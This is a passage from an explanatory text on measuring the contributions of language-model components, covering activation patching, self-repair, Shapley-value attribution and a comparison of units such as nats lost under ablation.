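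Whether an experiment breaks parts of a model or restores them can affect which parts it detects. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that if either of two parts is enough, breaking one has no effect on a working model, but restoring one repairs a model in which both are broken. If both parts are necessary, breaking one damages the working model, but restoring only one doesn't repair the broken model. Redundancy can also be partial, with later layers making up for only some of a loss. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), removing an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score lowers that score by only 0.2.

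Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit by averaging over every order in which the parts could be added. If we add calculation first, it raises the value from 0 to 1, and recall then adds nothing. If we add recall first, it gets the 1 and calculation gets 0. Averaging the two orders gives each part 0.5. In general, for a set N of parts, part i gets

φᵢ = (1/|N|) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(|N| − 1, |S|)

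where V(S) is the value with only the parts in S working, C counts the ways to choose a set as large as S from the other parts, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies this to individual neurons, shows that a part that never contributes gets zero and that interchangeable parts get equal values. The values always add up to the full effect.

That solves the problem of adding up, but it discards information about how the parts work together:

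| How the parts combine | Cost of removing calculation | Cost of removing recall | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

We therefore can't tell from a Shapley value of 0.5 for calculation whether the model would still get the answer without it. The value also depends on which alternatives we list. If the model could also get the answer just by copying it from above the question, the three routes share the credit equally. Calculation's value then falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although the model calculates exactly as before.

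Calculating exact values takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Ten parts need 1,024 combinations and 20 need about a million, so researchers usually have to estimate the values by sampling. Very small parts are also hard to measure. In Mishra's experiments, the effects of single neurons were too small to measure, and rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. In each of 50 such groups, the neurons' separate effects added up to a negative number, but removing the whole group usually had a positive effect.

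### Comparing the three units

| | Standard deviations | Calibrated operations | Nats lost under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one unit means | One ordinary standard deviation of the score, in a chosen collection of texts | One more operation in the calibration problems | The right token becomes 2.7 times less likely |
| What zero means | The average ordinary text or, in a profile, the response to the token outside its role | The score of matched problems that need no operations | Removing the capability does no more harm than the control |
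| Whether amounts add | Only for the same score and the same ordinary text | Operations do, but readings do only where the calibration is accurate | Not if parts are redundant or depend on each other, though Shapley values add up to the total |
| Comparing capabilities | Mostly compares how unusual they are | No, unless a sum and a translated sentence have some common measure | Yes, for their effects on the same output |
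| Comparing models | Only relative to each model's own spread | Yes, if researchers calibrate each model on the same problems | Yes, on the same outputs, though a confident model may lose less |
| Cost | Hundreds of prompts, then one run per new text | Matched problems for every format, then one run per new text | Extra runs for every text, plus random controls |

Only the causal unit puts arithmetic and translation on the same scale. Suppose a model answers a word problem in French, and removing arithmetic raises the loss by 3 nats, removing French raises it by 5, and removing both also raises it by 5. The answer depended more on French than on arithmetic, but the combined increase isn't 8, because a model that can't read the question can't use arithmetic to answer it. Shapley values would assign 1.5 nats to arithmetic and 3.5 to French. These figures don't measure how many arithmetic operations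 the model did. An eight-operation problem could show the same 3-nat increase as a one-operation problem if removing arithmetic ruined both answers equally.
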